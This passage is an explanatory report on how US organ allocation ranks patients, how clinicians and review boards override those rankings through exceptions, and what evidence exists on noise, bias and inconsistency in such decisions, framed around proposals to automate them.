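# Human overrides of algorithmic rankings in organ allocation, and the case for automating them

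## How are patients ranked for organs, and where do people change the ranking?

Organ allocation is the choice of which waiting patient receives an organ from a deceased donor. In the United States, software ranks the patients who could use the organ, using rules drafted by committees of clinicians and patients, and hospitals receive offers in that order. But doctors can ask for a patient to move up, surgeons can turn an organ down, and the staff who place organs can skip names on the list. An override is any human decision that changes a patient's computed priority or passes over the patient ranked first. Clinicians and ethicists disagree about whether overrides improve the ranking or make it worse, and some propose automating more of these decisions.

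The order matters because organs are scarce. About 100,000 people are on the US waiting list at any given time, most of them hoping for a kidney, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). UNOS's *How we match organs* reports 49,064 transplants in 2025. That was slightly more than the year before, but donation from deceased donors fell for the first time in over ten years, according to HealthDay's *New Federal Plan Aims to Use More Donor Organs, Improve Transplant Safety* (2026). Thousands of people die each year before they get an organ. Moving one patient up the list moves another down, and the second patient may die before getting another offer.

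### Who does what

Each transplant hospital decides whether to accept a patient as a candidate. Hospitals differ in whom they accept, so a patient turned down by one may get a transplant at another. Once a hospital accepts a patient, it enters the patient's blood type, test results and medical urgency into a national computer system.

Organ procurement organisations recover organs from people who have died, enter the donor's details and make the offers. There are 55 of them, according to Mondaq's *The OPO Rule And Your Hospital's Business Model*, and each covers its own region.

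The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) connects the hospitals and procurement organisations. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. Volunteer committees of transplant professionals, organ recipients and donor families develop the allocation policies, the network's board approves them, and programmers write them into the matching software. One contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), ran the network for more than 35 years. Recent legislation requires HRSA to make the network less dependent on UNOS, but UNOS was still running the matching system in January 2026, according to the blog post *UNOS continues to run the deceased-donor organ allocation system* (2026).

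### The match run

Once the donor (by registering) or the family has consented, the procurement organisation enters the donor's blood type, body size and location into the matching software. The software removes candidates ruled out by blood type, height, weight or another medical factor, then ranks the rest. The resulting list, called a match run, applies only to that organ, so the same person may come third for a liver on Monday and fortieth for a different liver on Tuesday because the donors differed in size or location.

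The ranking factors differ by organ. For livers and hearts, UNOS lists medical urgency, distance from the donor hospital and whether the candidate is a child. Kidney rankings also use waiting time, immune compatibility and expected survival benefit. Lung rankings use a single composite score, which is a weighted sum of several factors.

The procurement organisation then works down the list, starting with an offer to the first patient's hospital. The transplant team there has to decide quickly whether the organ suits the patient, because organs keep for only a limited time outside the body. If the team declines, the organisation offers the organ to the next patient's hospital.

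### The liver score

Livers are the easiest case to follow because urgency comes from a formula that anyone can work out by hand. The formula replaced cruder measures, which Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*. At first, urgency depended on time on the list and on whether the patient was in intensive care, on an ordinary ward or at home. From 1996, doctors graded five signs of liver disease from 1 to 3 and added up the grades. For two of those signs, fluid in the abdomen and mental confusion, a clinician has to judge the severity.

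In 2002 the network adopted the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, which uses blood tests alone:

MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood. INR, the international normalised ratio, measures how slowly the blood clots, and a failing liver makes too little of the clotting proteins. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, as they often do in late liver disease. The "ln" is the natural logarithm, so the score depends on the proportion by which each value rises. Doubling creatinine adds 6.6 points, whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 4, while doubling bilirubin adds only 2.6.

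Values below 1 count as 1, which keeps the logarithms from going negative, and creatinine above 4 counts as 4. Scores run from 6 to 40. A higher score means a greater risk of dying within 90 days without a transplant. The formula does not estimate how well the patient would do after one.

The network added sodium to the score in 2016. The version now in force, MELD 3.0, took effect on 13 July 2023, and OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation* (2022) sets it out in full:

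MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 (137 − sodium) − 0.24 (137 − sodium) ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 1.85 (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 (3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine) + 6

The formula adds sex and albumin, a protein that the liver makes. Terms that multiply two measurements reduce the weight of one when the other is already bad. For instance, low sodium adds fewer points when bilirubin is high. Sodium counts only between 125 and 137, albumin only between 1.5 and 3.5, and the ceiling on creatinine drops from 4 to 3.

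The 1.33 points for women correct a known fault in the old formula. Muscle produces creatinine and women tend to have less muscle, so a woman whose kidneys were failing as badly as a man's got a lower score. The new formula predicts death only slightly better than the old one. Dale and colleagues report a c-statistic (the chance that a formula ranks a patient who dies above one who survives) of 0.869 for the new formula and 0.862 for the old. They also cite an estimate that the new formula would prevent at least 20 deaths on the waiting list a year.

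### Two patients and an exception

For example, two patients might have the same blood type and both be near enough to the donor hospital to compete for the same liver. Patient A has a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1.5. Under the 2002 formula, Patient A's score is 5.24 + 6.58 + 3.88 + 6.43, which rounds to 22. Patient B has values of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0, which give a score of 1.53 + 2.04 + 0 + 6.43, or 10, so Patient A ranks well ahead.

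But B has liver cancer. The blood tests measure how well the liver and kidneys work, and B's organs still work fairly well. The tests do not measure the tumour, which may grow too advanced for a transplant to cure while B's score is still 10. In cases like this, a hospital that believes the standard score understates a patient's need can ask the network for extra priority, called an exception.

The network sets most liver exception scores relative to the median MELD score at transplant, which is the middle score among people who recently received livers at hospitals near the donor. HRSA's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026) gives "minus 3 points" as an example. If the median is 28, B's exception score is 25, and B ranks ahead of A.

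The real medians vary from place to place. In HRSA's *Median MELD at Transplant by Donor Hospital* (2026) the figure is 31 for hospitals in Anchorage, 29 for those in Phoenix and 27 for the hospital in Page, Arizona. At minus 3, B would have 28 points for a liver from Anchorage and 24 for one from Page, and nobody would know which until the match ran. (HRSA updated the medians again in September 2026.)

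Patient A's score can change too. Under MELD 3.0, a man with A's results still gets 22 if his sodium is 137 and his albumin is 3.5. If his sodium is 130 and his albumin is 2.8, both plausible in advanced liver disease, he gets 26, and a woman with the same results gets 28. Either score would rank above B's 25. So changing the formula can make some of the adjustments that people would otherwise make through exceptions, or cancel the effect of those exceptions.

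When a hospital requests an exception for a patient who meets written criteria for one of nine diagnoses, the software approves it automatically. UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) lists the nine and calls liver cancer the most common. All other requests go to the National Liver Review Board, a nationwide pool of liver transplant doctors who have voted on requests since 2019. If the reviewers don't respond within 21 days, the request is approved by default.

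The same article from UPMC, a hospital system in Pittsburgh, describes an analysis of 4,179 liver-cancer requests that fell outside the automatic criteria between July 2022 and July 2024. The board approved 84% and denied 15%, and hospitals withdrew the other 1% after approval. Denied patients had, on average, almost three times as much of a protein that signals aggressive tumours as approved patients, so the reviewers were evidently responding to a real medical difference. But that average doesn't show whether two reviewers would have agreed on the same patient.

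Exception scores have at times been the norm for young children. When OPTN revised the separate children's formula in 2022, almost two thirds of candidates under 12 had one, so the formula itself was probably the problem.

### Heart status

Hearts have no formula of this kind. An adult candidate falls into one of six statuses, which depend mainly on the treatment the patient is receiving. This is a shortened version of the criteria in OPTN's *Adult Heart Allocation*:

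| Heart status | Typical ways to qualify |
|---|---|
| 1 | A machine outside the body that takes over for heart and lungs (ECMO), or a surgically implanted pump for both sides of the heart with which the patient cannot go home |
| 2 | A balloon pump in the aorta, another temporary pump that doctors insert through a blood vessel, or a dangerous heart rhythm |
| 3 | High-dose heart-stimulating drugs with continuous monitoring, or an implanted pump with complications such as infection |
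| 4 | An implanted pump with which the patient can live at home, stimulating drugs without monitoring, or certain diagnoses |
| 5 | Waiting for another organ at the same hospital |
| 6 | All other active candidates |

ECMO qualifies a patient for status 1 for seven days, and a balloon pump qualifies a patient for status 2 for fourteen. After that, the hospital can apply to extend the status, or it can list the patient at status 3, which covers longer use of either device. If the hospital does nothing, a status 1 patient drops automatically to status 6, or to status 5 if the patient is also waiting for another organ at the same hospital. There are exceptions here too, and regional review boards judge them.

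The tiers use treatment to measure how sick a patient is, assuming that doctors give the most drastic support to the sickest patients. This works only as long as the queue does not influence which treatment doctors choose. In September 2025 the network amended its requirements for two of the status 2 devices, the balloon pump and the pumps inserted through a blood vessel.

### Four places where people change the outcome

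A hospital has to decide to request an exception to a patient's calculated score, and someone has to write the case. Reviewers then vote on requests that fall outside the automatic criteria. A patient whose doctors never apply keeps the calculated score, even if the case would have been strong.

**Treatment and data entry.** The software ranks patients using the data hospitals enter. Hospitals directly affect a heart patient's rank. A candidate becomes status 1 when the hospital files a form stating that the patient meets the criteria, and the doctors choose which pump or drug to use. Treatment also affects liver rankings. A patient who has had dialysis at least twice in the past week receives the maximum creatinine value, whatever the blood test showed, because dialysis removes creatinine from the blood and would otherwise hide the kidney failure. For a man with patient A's results and normal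 sodium and albumin, this rule raises the MELD 3.0 score from 22 to 30.

**Accepting or declining.** The patient at the top of the match run receives an offer, which the hospital accepts or declines. Some hospitals take kidneys from older or sicker donors, while others mostly refuse them. Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist at NYU Langone Health, told the Associated Press that a large study found about a 16-fold difference between centres in how quickly patients got a kidney. He attributed part of the gap to surgeons' differing experience with difficult organs. Two patients with equal priority can have very different prospects because they are waiting at different hospitals.

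The procurement organisation can also skip patients on the match run and place the organ with someone further down, which is called out-of-sequence allocation. A refusal leaves the sequence intact because the higher-ranked patient's hospital received the offer and turned it down, whereas a hospital whose patient is skipped may never receive the offer. HRSA features the practice on the network's home page, *Strengthening organ donation and procurement safety*, as a matter of public trust and patient safety.

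### Noise, bias and manipulation

An override can go wrong in ways that need different remedies, and everyday talk of "unfairness" runs them together.

Noise is unwanted variation in judgements of the same or equivalent cases. Suppose two hospitals send the review board nearly identical requests for two patients with the same tumour, and one set of reviewers approves while the other denies. The patient with the stricter reviewers loses the place that approval would have given, even if neither set is prejudiced and the average decision over many cases is exactly right.

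Bias is error in a consistent direction, and it can come from a person or a formula. The original MELD score applied the same formula to every patient, but it was biased against women. For example, a woman with a creatinine of 1.2 would always score about two points lower than a man with equally damaged kidneys and a creatinine of 1.5.

Manipulation means changing treatment, data or reports to raise a patient's priority. For example, a hospital manipulates the list if it records two dialysis sessions that never took place, raising patient A's score from 22 to 30. Manipulation depends on intent, which is hard for outsiders to judge. A doctor who starts real dialysis a few days early, partly to raise the score, leaves the same entry in the records as a doctor who does so only to treat the patient's kidneys.

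Assigning more reviewers to each case, or using a fixed rule, will reduce noise. Neither corrects a bias that all the reviewers share or that is built into the rule. A fixed rule may also make manipulation easier, because a hospital can see exactly which entry earns the points.

### The claim

In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) write that ranking by MELD is simplistic and that there are doubts about its accuracy. Clinicians and transplant committees therefore have to weigh other considerations, such as the expected outcome, and adjust decisions for particular circumstances. That human input "potentially risks inconsistency, the influence of cognitive biases and deliberate manipulation". They see this as one reason to consider more complex algorithms, though they do not conclude that AI should allocate livers. Some formulas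 already in use include more of the factors committees would otherwise weigh, and they give the example of the UK's Transplant Benefit Score, which ranks patients by predicted survival gain.

The claim appears in two sentences of an ethics paper's background section, which cite two sources, one of them an article on a German organ donation scandal. The paper's own data are about attitudes and come from a survey of 172 members of the UK public. Of these, 89% expected AI to be more consistent than humans and 82% expected it to be less biased, but 87% wanted a transplant committee to be able to override it.

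## How much do exception decisions vary between reviewers, regions and hospitals?

The inconsistency that Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues warn of is easiest to measure in exception requests, because each one leaves a record of the request and the decision. Hospitals can vary in how often they request exceptions, and review boards in how often they approve them. For livers, both rates varied widely from one part of the US to another. For hearts, hospitals differ greatly in how often they request exceptions, but the boards approve almost all of them.

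### Livers under eleven regional boards

Before the national board took over in 2019, eleven regional boards judged liver exceptions, each for the hospitals in its own region and without a common set of rules. *Proposal to Establish a National Liver Review Board* (Prentice, 2017) lists differences in which hospitals could have a seat, how long members served and how they rotated. Most regions had also adopted "regional agreements", which set their own criteria for particular diagnoses.

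Gish, Wong and colleagues (2015), in *United Network for Organ Sharing regional variations in appeal denial rates*, measured how differently these boards voted. They obtained 6,533 applications from 2005 to 2008, covering 3,337 patients, and concentrated on conditions for which national policy set no standard award, where the boards had the most discretion. One blinded analyst coded the diagnoses in each case, and two others checked the coding. After exclusions, 3,161 applications from 3,060 patients remained.

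One region's board denied none of its initial applications, while another's denied 45.3%. Because the mix of diseases might have differed between regions, Gish and colleagues also compared the boards on the three most common reasons for a request. Their comparison left out the region with no denials, so the last three rows understate the gaps between regions.

| Reason for the request | Lowest regional denial rate | Highest regional denial rate |
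|---|---|---|
| All reasons | 0% | 45.3% |
| Fluid in the abdomen or chest that treatment fails to clear | 24.1% | 80% |
| Infection of the bile ducts or blood | 6.1% | 48.5% |
| Bleeding | 8.3% | 75% |

The bleeding figures are not very reliable, since only 232 patients had bleeding as the main reason for a first application and some regions may have judged only a few of them. The fluid figures are more reliable because they are based on 854 patients.

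A statistical model that accounted for repeat applications from the same patient gave similar results. Based on its coefficients, the odds of denial in region 1 were about four times those in region 2. Adjusting for the number of diagnoses on the application barely changed the regional differences.

Patients denied an exception were less likely to receive a transplant. Among patients whose outcome was known by July 2013, 82.4% of those with an approved exception received a transplant, compared with 65.7% of those without one (an odds ratio of 2.45). This ratio did not differ detectably between regions, so Gish and colleagues infer that regional differences in denials partly explain why transplant rates also varied, from 65.9% of these patients in region 1 to 84.2% in region 8.

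The inference is reasonable, but in the region with no denials, 76.8% of applicants received a transplant, slightly below the overall 77.7%. The rate there may not have been higher because approved patients were competing with one another for the same livers. Approved and denied patients also differed medically, so the ratio of 2.45 does not isolate the effect of approval.

Gish and colleagues summarise two earlier comparisons that also found large gaps between regions. Rodriguez-Luna and colleagues (2005) found that regional boards approved between 28% and 75% of petitions for conditions outside the standard list, and that the scores they granted varied too. Argo and colleagues (2011) found that the share of patients who received an exception for symptoms ranged from 1.5% to 6.2% by region.

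The largest of these studies, *MELD Exceptions and Rates of Waiting List Outcomes* (Massie, Caffo and colleagues, 2011), followed 88,981 adult liver candidates from 2002 to 2010. It counted patients who received an exception, so its figures reflect both hospitals' decisions to request exceptions and review boards' decisions to grant them. The share with an exception ranged by region from 11.9% to 18.8% for liver cancer and from 3.7% to 9.5% for all other conditions. The highest region was about 1.6 times the lowest for cancer and 2.6 times for everything else. The wider relative variation for other conditions is consistent with looser criteria leaving more room for judgement, since liver cancer had written national criteria and many of the other conditions did not.

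Exception rates varied more widely when Massie and colleagues divided the country by organ procurement organisation rather than by region, ranging from 0% to 21.4% for cancer and from 0% to 13.1% for other conditions. Exceptions for conditions other than cancer also rose over time, from 7.0% of candidates in 2002 to 13.5% in 2008. Goldberg and Olthoff (2014), in *Standardizing MELD Exceptions*, likewise describe steady growth in the use of exceptions.

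The regional gap in approvals had narrowed by the boards' last years but had not closed. Prentice reports that between July 2014 and June 2015 the boards approved 88.4% of requests on average, with a regional range of 75.8% to 93.5%. Those figures include appeals and extensions, which Gish and colleagues left out of their denial rates, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. The share of liver recipients who had an exception score at transplant still differed widely, at 29% in one region and 61% in another (not counting the most urgent patients, who have a status instead of a score).

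### Hearts: the hospital asks and the patient moves up

A liver patient has to wait for the board's vote before getting the extra points, but a heart patient moves up to the requested status as soon as the hospital submits the exception form, and the regional board reviews the request afterwards.

*High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) covers all 30,369 adults who joined the US heart list between October 2018 and May 2025, at 143 hospitals. Hospitals requested an exception for 11,508 of them, or 38%. The rate at individual hospitals ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 25.9%. The extremes may be small programmes, where two or three patients can produce either rate. But the overall rate is well above the median, so some hospitals with many patients must request exceptions far more often than the typical hospital.

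The boards varied much less. They approved 96.9% of the 32,714 applications they reviewed, and regional rates ranged from 94.5% to 97.9%. That difference is too large to be chance, given so many applications, but it would affect about 3 applicants in 100.

Loyalty to their own region is unlikely to explain why reviewers approve so many requests. Since October 2018, each region's board has reviewed requests from other regions instead of its own (Lindblad and Lehman, 2019, *Four-Month Monitoring of Heart Allocation Proposal to Modify the Heart Allocation System*). Minutes from OPTN (2019) show that most requests in the first months of this arrangement were approved, whichever region reviewed them.

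Patients held the higher status while awaiting a decision and during any appeal, which further weakened the review. A form took a median of three days to reach the board. The first reviewer then had up to three days to vote, after which the other members voted and the majority decided. Of the 11,508 patients, 3,007 received a heart before the board had the form. If the review took three days after that, 4,995 patients (43%) received a heart before it ended.

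The boards denied the requests of 174 of those 3,007 patients, but only after the transplants had taken place. Of these patients, 74 had received their hearts at status 1 and 86 at status 2. Ahn and colleagues worked out what status they would have had without the exception. Of the 74 at status 1, 48 would have dropped only to status 2. But of the 86 at status 2, 43 would have dropped to status 4 and 24 to status 6, the lowest active tier.

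Match run records are available for 163 of these transplants. If the patients had stayed at their expected status, the hearts could have gone to 11,374 other candidates. That is about 70 candidates per heart, but each heart could go to only one of them, so the exceptions redirected at most 163 hearts. Within six weeks, 163 of the candidates whom the exceptions had pushed down (coincidentally the same number) had died or become too sick for a transplant, while 3,898 had received another heart. Nobody can tell which of the deaths a different order would have prevented.

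The count of candidates passed over is conservative in one respect, since Ahn and colleagues placed each exception patient at the top of the tier where the patient would otherwise have been. But it may still be too high, because a hospital that knew of the denial immediately might have taken new measurements and qualified the patient for a high status by the ordinary route. The records also omit some qualifying conditions, such as dangerous heart rhythms, unless the hospital had applied on that basis.

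Exceptions at status 1, the top of the list, have also increased quickly. *Variability in Status 1 Exception Practices and Candidate Outcomes* (Narang, Cascino and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,123 patients whom hospitals listed at status 1 between October 2018 and July 2024. Over that period, status 1 rose from 7.1% to 14.4% of all listings. Exceptions accounted for all of this growth, rising from 2.3% to 9.8% of all listings, while status 1 listings under the ordinary criteria went from 4.8% to 4.6%. By 2024, about two thirds of status 1 patients had an exception.

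The use of exceptions varied widely between hospitals and regions, and Narang and colleagues judge that patients with exceptions appear less ill than the others at status 1. The number of exception patients quadrupled in six years, while the number who met the standard criteria stayed the same. This seems more likely to reflect a change in how hospitals use the exception form than a rise in the number of patients whom the criteria fail to describe.

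### Why variation is not yet noise

Variation in decisions counts as noise only if the cases are the same or equivalent, and none of these studies compares such cases. They compare decisions by different boards and hospitals about different patients, and at least three things other than noise could produce the gaps.

Some of the variation may reflect case mix, since one region's patients may have been sicker or had stronger grounds for an exception. Gish and colleagues had no data on severity and used the number of diagnoses as a stand-in, which they admit is not ideal. They found that the regions' most common diagnoses were fairly similar. Severity could explain part of why one board denied 24% of patients with uncontrolled fluid and another 80%, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In hearts, 60.7% of the patients with a denied request already had an implanted pump when they joined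 the list, against 46.9% of the others. A hospital that implants a lot of pumps would therefore see more denials even if every board applied the same standard.

Where livers are scarce, patients need a higher score to get one, so hospitals have more reason to ask for extra points and review boards have more reason to grant them. Argo and colleagues ask in their title whether the regional differences are "a response to organ shortage". Treating patients the same everywhere can also have unequal effects. *Regional Variation in Appropriateness of Non-Hepatocellular Carcinoma Model for End-Stage Liver Disease Exception* (2020) found that exceptions for conditions other than liver cancer were appropriate for the nation as a whole but gave patients too much priority in many regions. Scarcity probably doesn't explain all of the variation, though. Prentice notes the theory that regional agreements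 create differences even among regions with similar patients and organ supplies.

A board's approval rate depends on which patients hospitals submit. Suppose two regions each have 100 patients with the same disease, and 60 in each region meet the board's standard. Hospitals in the first region submit only those 60, and its board approves them all. Hospitals in the second submit all 100, and its board turns down 40. The denial rates are 0% and 40%, close to the full range that Gish and colleagues found, even though both boards applied the same standard and granted exceptions to the same kinds of patients.

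Boards can also look more consistent than they are because hospitals choose which requests to submit. If hospitals learn what their board refuses and stop asking for it, a strict board and a lenient one can both approve 95% of requests.

Gish and colleagues cite evidence that approval rates differed substantially between hospitals in the same region. These hospitals had the same board, so regional agreements cannot explain the variation. The remaining explanations are differences between their patients, how well each hospital wrote up its cases, and chance.

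Even where the boards did differ, the cause may have been a difference in regional rules. If one region's agreement accepted uncontrolled fluid as grounds for an exception and another's did not, each board could have applied its own rule consistently. A patient living near the boundary would still have had good reason to complain. A single national rule would have addressed that complaint, but adding reviewers to each board would not have.

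### The same file before two panels

Measuring noise directly would require giving the same files to two panels, neither aware of the other, and counting how often they disagree. No such test appears to have been published for US exception requests, though the committee that oversees the national liver board tried to arrange one in the board's first year.

In June 2019 the chair of the National Liver Review Board subcommittee was looking for a way to run blinded case reviews (OPTN, 2019). By August there were complaints that reviewers were inconsistent. OPTN's *National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Workgroup Meeting Minutes* (2019) for that month describe a plan to send every subcommittee member the same set of about 20 anonymised cases, with the original votes, and have them fill in a common scoring sheet. Staff said they could not put artificial cases into the live system. In November a member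 proposed sending reviewers fake cases outside that system. Others supported the idea, but members were still discussing whether it was feasible when OPTN's *National Liver Review Board Subcommittee Meeting Summary* (2019) ends.

Members at the August meeting also identified a natural version of the test. Some patients are listed at two hospitals, and each hospital has to request its own exception, so two sets of reviewers may reach opposite decisions about the same person. The members expected this to be rare and agreed to track it as far as possible. The comparison would be imperfect anyway, because the two hospitals write separate accounts of the patient and the better-written request may be the one approved.

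Two competent reviewers could read a file the same way and still vote differently. OPTN's *National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Workgroup Meeting Minutes* (2019) for July record a discussion of how a reviewer should vote when undecided. Some members thought the candidate should get the benefit of the doubt. Others pointed out that the candidate already had a calculated score, and that being generous to exception patients disadvantages everyone without an exception. Both positions are defensible, and if reviewers differ on this, the outcome of a borderline case depends partly on who reviews it.

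At the same meeting, the members decided that a hospital's representatives could not join the committee's own calls about an appeal. One member had worried that representatives would bring in emotional bias and make decisions less consistent. Yet OPTN's *National Liver Review Board Operational Guidelines* let the hospital send someone to argue for the patient at the previous stage, when an appeals team discusses the case by telephone. The outcome at that stage can also depend on chance, because the patient gets the exception automatically if fewer than five of the team's nine members join the call and the same thing happens at the second attempt.

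### Four votes out of five

Without a direct test, the voting rule gives some idea of how much disagreement to expect. The system assigns each non-standard liver request at random to five reviewers, and four of them must approve it. Suppose each reviewer has a probability p of approving a particular case, and that they don't influence one another. Then the panel's probability of approval is

P = 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

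If 80% of reviewers would support a case and five vote independently, the probability of exactly four approvals is 0.410 and the probability of five is 0.328. A case that needs at least four approvals would therefore pass with probability 0.74 and fail about a quarter of the time.

If each panel approves with probability P, the chance that one of two separate panels approves and the other denies is 2P(1 − P), or 39% here. If three votes were enough for approval, P would rise to 0.94 and the chance of disagreement would fall to 11%.

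Three votes are not always more consistent than four. The table gives the same calculations for other cases.

| Chance that one reviewer approves | Four votes needed: panel approves | Four votes needed: two panels disagree | Three votes needed: panel approves | Three votes needed: two panels disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 6% | 16% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 53% | 50% | 84% | 27% |
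| 0.8 | 74% | 39% | 94% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 15% | 99% | 2% |

The four-vote rule is least predictable for cases that about 70% of reviewers favour, and a three-vote rule for cases that about half favour. Which rule is more consistent overall depends on which kind of case is more common. Consistency is only one consideration, since a board that approved every request would be perfectly consistent. Requiring three votes instead of four also approves more patients, each of whom moves ahead of someone else.

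The four-vote rule was still in force in June 2025, when the subcommittee was considering a change to "simply more than half", according to OPTN's *National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Subcommittee* (2025). One member explained that the rule was originally meant to ensure a supermajority, and added that the change would be more efficient. Members asked to see how many more requests would have passed under the lower threshold. The vote counts needed to answer this would also allow a better estimate of noise, because they would show how often reviewers split 3–2 or 4–1 rather than voting unanimously.

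Because panels are chosen at random, a hospital can improve its chances by resubmitting a denied request as a new case. An official appeal goes back to the same five reviewers, who can consider whatever the hospital has added, but a new case goes to a new random panel. According to the June 2019 minutes, some hospitals were withdrawing denied requests and submitting them as new cases, though a member pointed out that this can be legitimate, for instance when the hospital's own mistake caused the denial. At p = 0.8, a second panel raises the chance of at least one approval from 74% to 93%, even if nothing about the patient has changed.

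Actual approval rates limit how often two review panels could disagree. The board denied 15% of the liver-cancer requests that UPMC describes. If every request had the same 15% chance of denial, two panels deciding independently would disagree on 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 of them, or about 26%. Real cases differ, and the more of them that are clear approvals or denials, the lower the rate, down to zero if every case were clear. The true rate for these requests is therefore somewhere between 0% and 26%, and the approval rate alone isn't enough to narrow that range.

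Boards approved 96.9% of heart requests, so by the same calculation, two boards with that approval rate could disagree on at most about 6% of them. A patient's chance of a heart exception depends far more on whether the hospital requests one than on which board reviews the request, and a different voting rule would not change that.

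## Which cognitive biases affect people who choose between patients?

Experiments show that members of the public often change their answer when they see the same kidney dilemma again, and that the available options affect whom they choose. The evidence that clinicians stereotype patients by race and sex is more mixed. Researchers found differences in how clinicians talked about heart patients, but little or no difference in how clinicians rated them. Anchoring, group pressure and favouring the patient in front of the doctor are also plausible, but the evidence for them in transplantation is mostly indirect.

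### The same dilemma again

Researchers can repeat a case more easily in a survey than in a live review system. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked volunteers which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their details to make the pairs harder to recognise.

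The analysis covered 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. People almost never changed their answers on pairs of patients where nearly everyone agreed. On the three hard pairs in the second study, 12–14% of answers differed from the person's own usual choice. The figure was 10% for the only pair that divided people in the first study. (The abstract gives a range of 10–18%, which is wider than the results for individual pairs.) Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study answered every repeated pair the same way each time.

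In one hard pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life and patient B would gain 20. But B had waited longer (seven years versus five) and could work more hours a week after the transplant (30 versus 10). Respondents chose A in about 63% of answers.

The 12–14% figures understate how often two of the same person's answers conflict. If someone picks A 80% of the time, 20% of their answers depart from their usual choice, but two of their answers chosen at random differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Across a group, the chance that two answers from the same person differ is 2(q − q² − s²), where q is the average share of unusual answers and s is the standard deviation of that share between people. The table applies this formula to the published figures and compares the results with the chance that two different people disagree.

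| Years of life gained (A, B) | Answers favouring A | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 20 | 63% | 47% | 20% |
| 10, 20 | 53% | 50% | 19% |
| 5, 10 | 72% | 40% | 17% |

So about 60% of the disagreement between people on these cases comes from stable differences in what they value, and the rest comes from individuals being inconsistent. Asking each person several times and averaging the answers would remove the inconsistency but leave the difference in values. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, report a similar spread of opinion on 14 kidney dilemmas, most of them simple: 17% of human answers went against the majority. (Language models went against it less often, which may hide real disagreement.)

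A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar rates of reversal among 404 people who completed three to five sessions, with each repeated pair of patients appearing twice per session. On average, 6–20% of answers departed from the person's usual choice, depending on the pair. The rate was lowest when seven of the eight listed factors favoured the same patient, and higher when the factors were evenly split.

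Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of inconsistent choices. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, people took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 for one pair of patients). They were also less consistent when their other answers implied they valued the two patients about equally.

Some of the reversals may not be errors. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied more on their most important factor as the sessions went on. This could mean that they were tired or that they had worked out what they thought, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that four interview participants changed their minds about whether a factor was relevant while they were reasoning about it. Two of them did so when the interviewer asked why a patient's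 dependents mattered.

These experiments are good evidence that laypeople are inconsistent about hypothetical patients. Clinicians may well be more consistent, because they have training, full records and more than ten seconds to decide. But review boards receive a disproportionate share of hard requests, and hard cases are where the volunteers were inconsistent.

### Framing and the choice of answers

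Framing occurs when people make different decisions depending on how the same facts are presented. For example, a surgeon might accept a risky organ if told that nine in ten recipients survive the first year, but decline it if told that one in ten dies in that year.

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested a related effect by changing the available answers instead of the wording. In 15 questions about who should get a kidney, one group of 60 people had to choose a patient, while another group of 62 could also choose a coin flip. Each person answered each question once, so the experiment doesn't measure reversals.

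People who could flip a coin instead of choosing did so in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%. In the group that had to choose, the more popular patients received 83% of the votes. They would have received 77% if the people who would rather flip a coin had split evenly, and 89% if those people had leaned the same way as everyone else. So it seems that many people who would rather flip a coin do lean towards one patient, but less strongly than the people who choose outright.

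McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people have to choose between them, they overwhelmingly give the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most prefer a coin flip when that is an option.

This matters for review boards because members must approve or deny even when they are undecided. A yes-or-no vote does not record that indecision, so a unanimous panel may include several people who could barely decide. Both groups in the experiment answered the same questions, so the comparison is sound evidence about the public, but McElfresh and colleagues did not test clinicians.

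### First impressions and stereotypes

Anchoring means starting from an early impression and adjusting it too little as more information arrives. A stereotype is a belief about a group that people use to fill in what they don't know about an individual. Stereotypes can shape a clinician's early impression of a patient, since race and sex are often among the first things the clinician learns.

The best tests give clinicians vignettes, written case histories that are identical except for the patient's race or sex, so medical differences can't explain a difference in the answers. The main experiments concern the choice between a heart transplant and a ventricular assist device, an implanted pump that helps the heart. Hospitals make this choice before a patient joins the waiting list, so a biased decision can keep someone out of the ranking.

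Breathett, Yee and colleagues (2019), in *Does Race Influence Decision Making for Advanced Heart Failure Therapies?*, randomly gave 422 members of a national heart failure organisation a vignette about either a Black man or a white man. The clinicians did not know the purpose of the study. Their ratings for transplants and pumps did not differ overall by the patient's race.

In one subgroup, clinicians aged 40 or over, the effect of the Black man's race on the transplant rating was 0.58 points lower than among younger clinicians. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.15 to −0.0002, so the result was only just statistically significant. The analysis also tested several participant characteristics, which makes a chance finding more likely.

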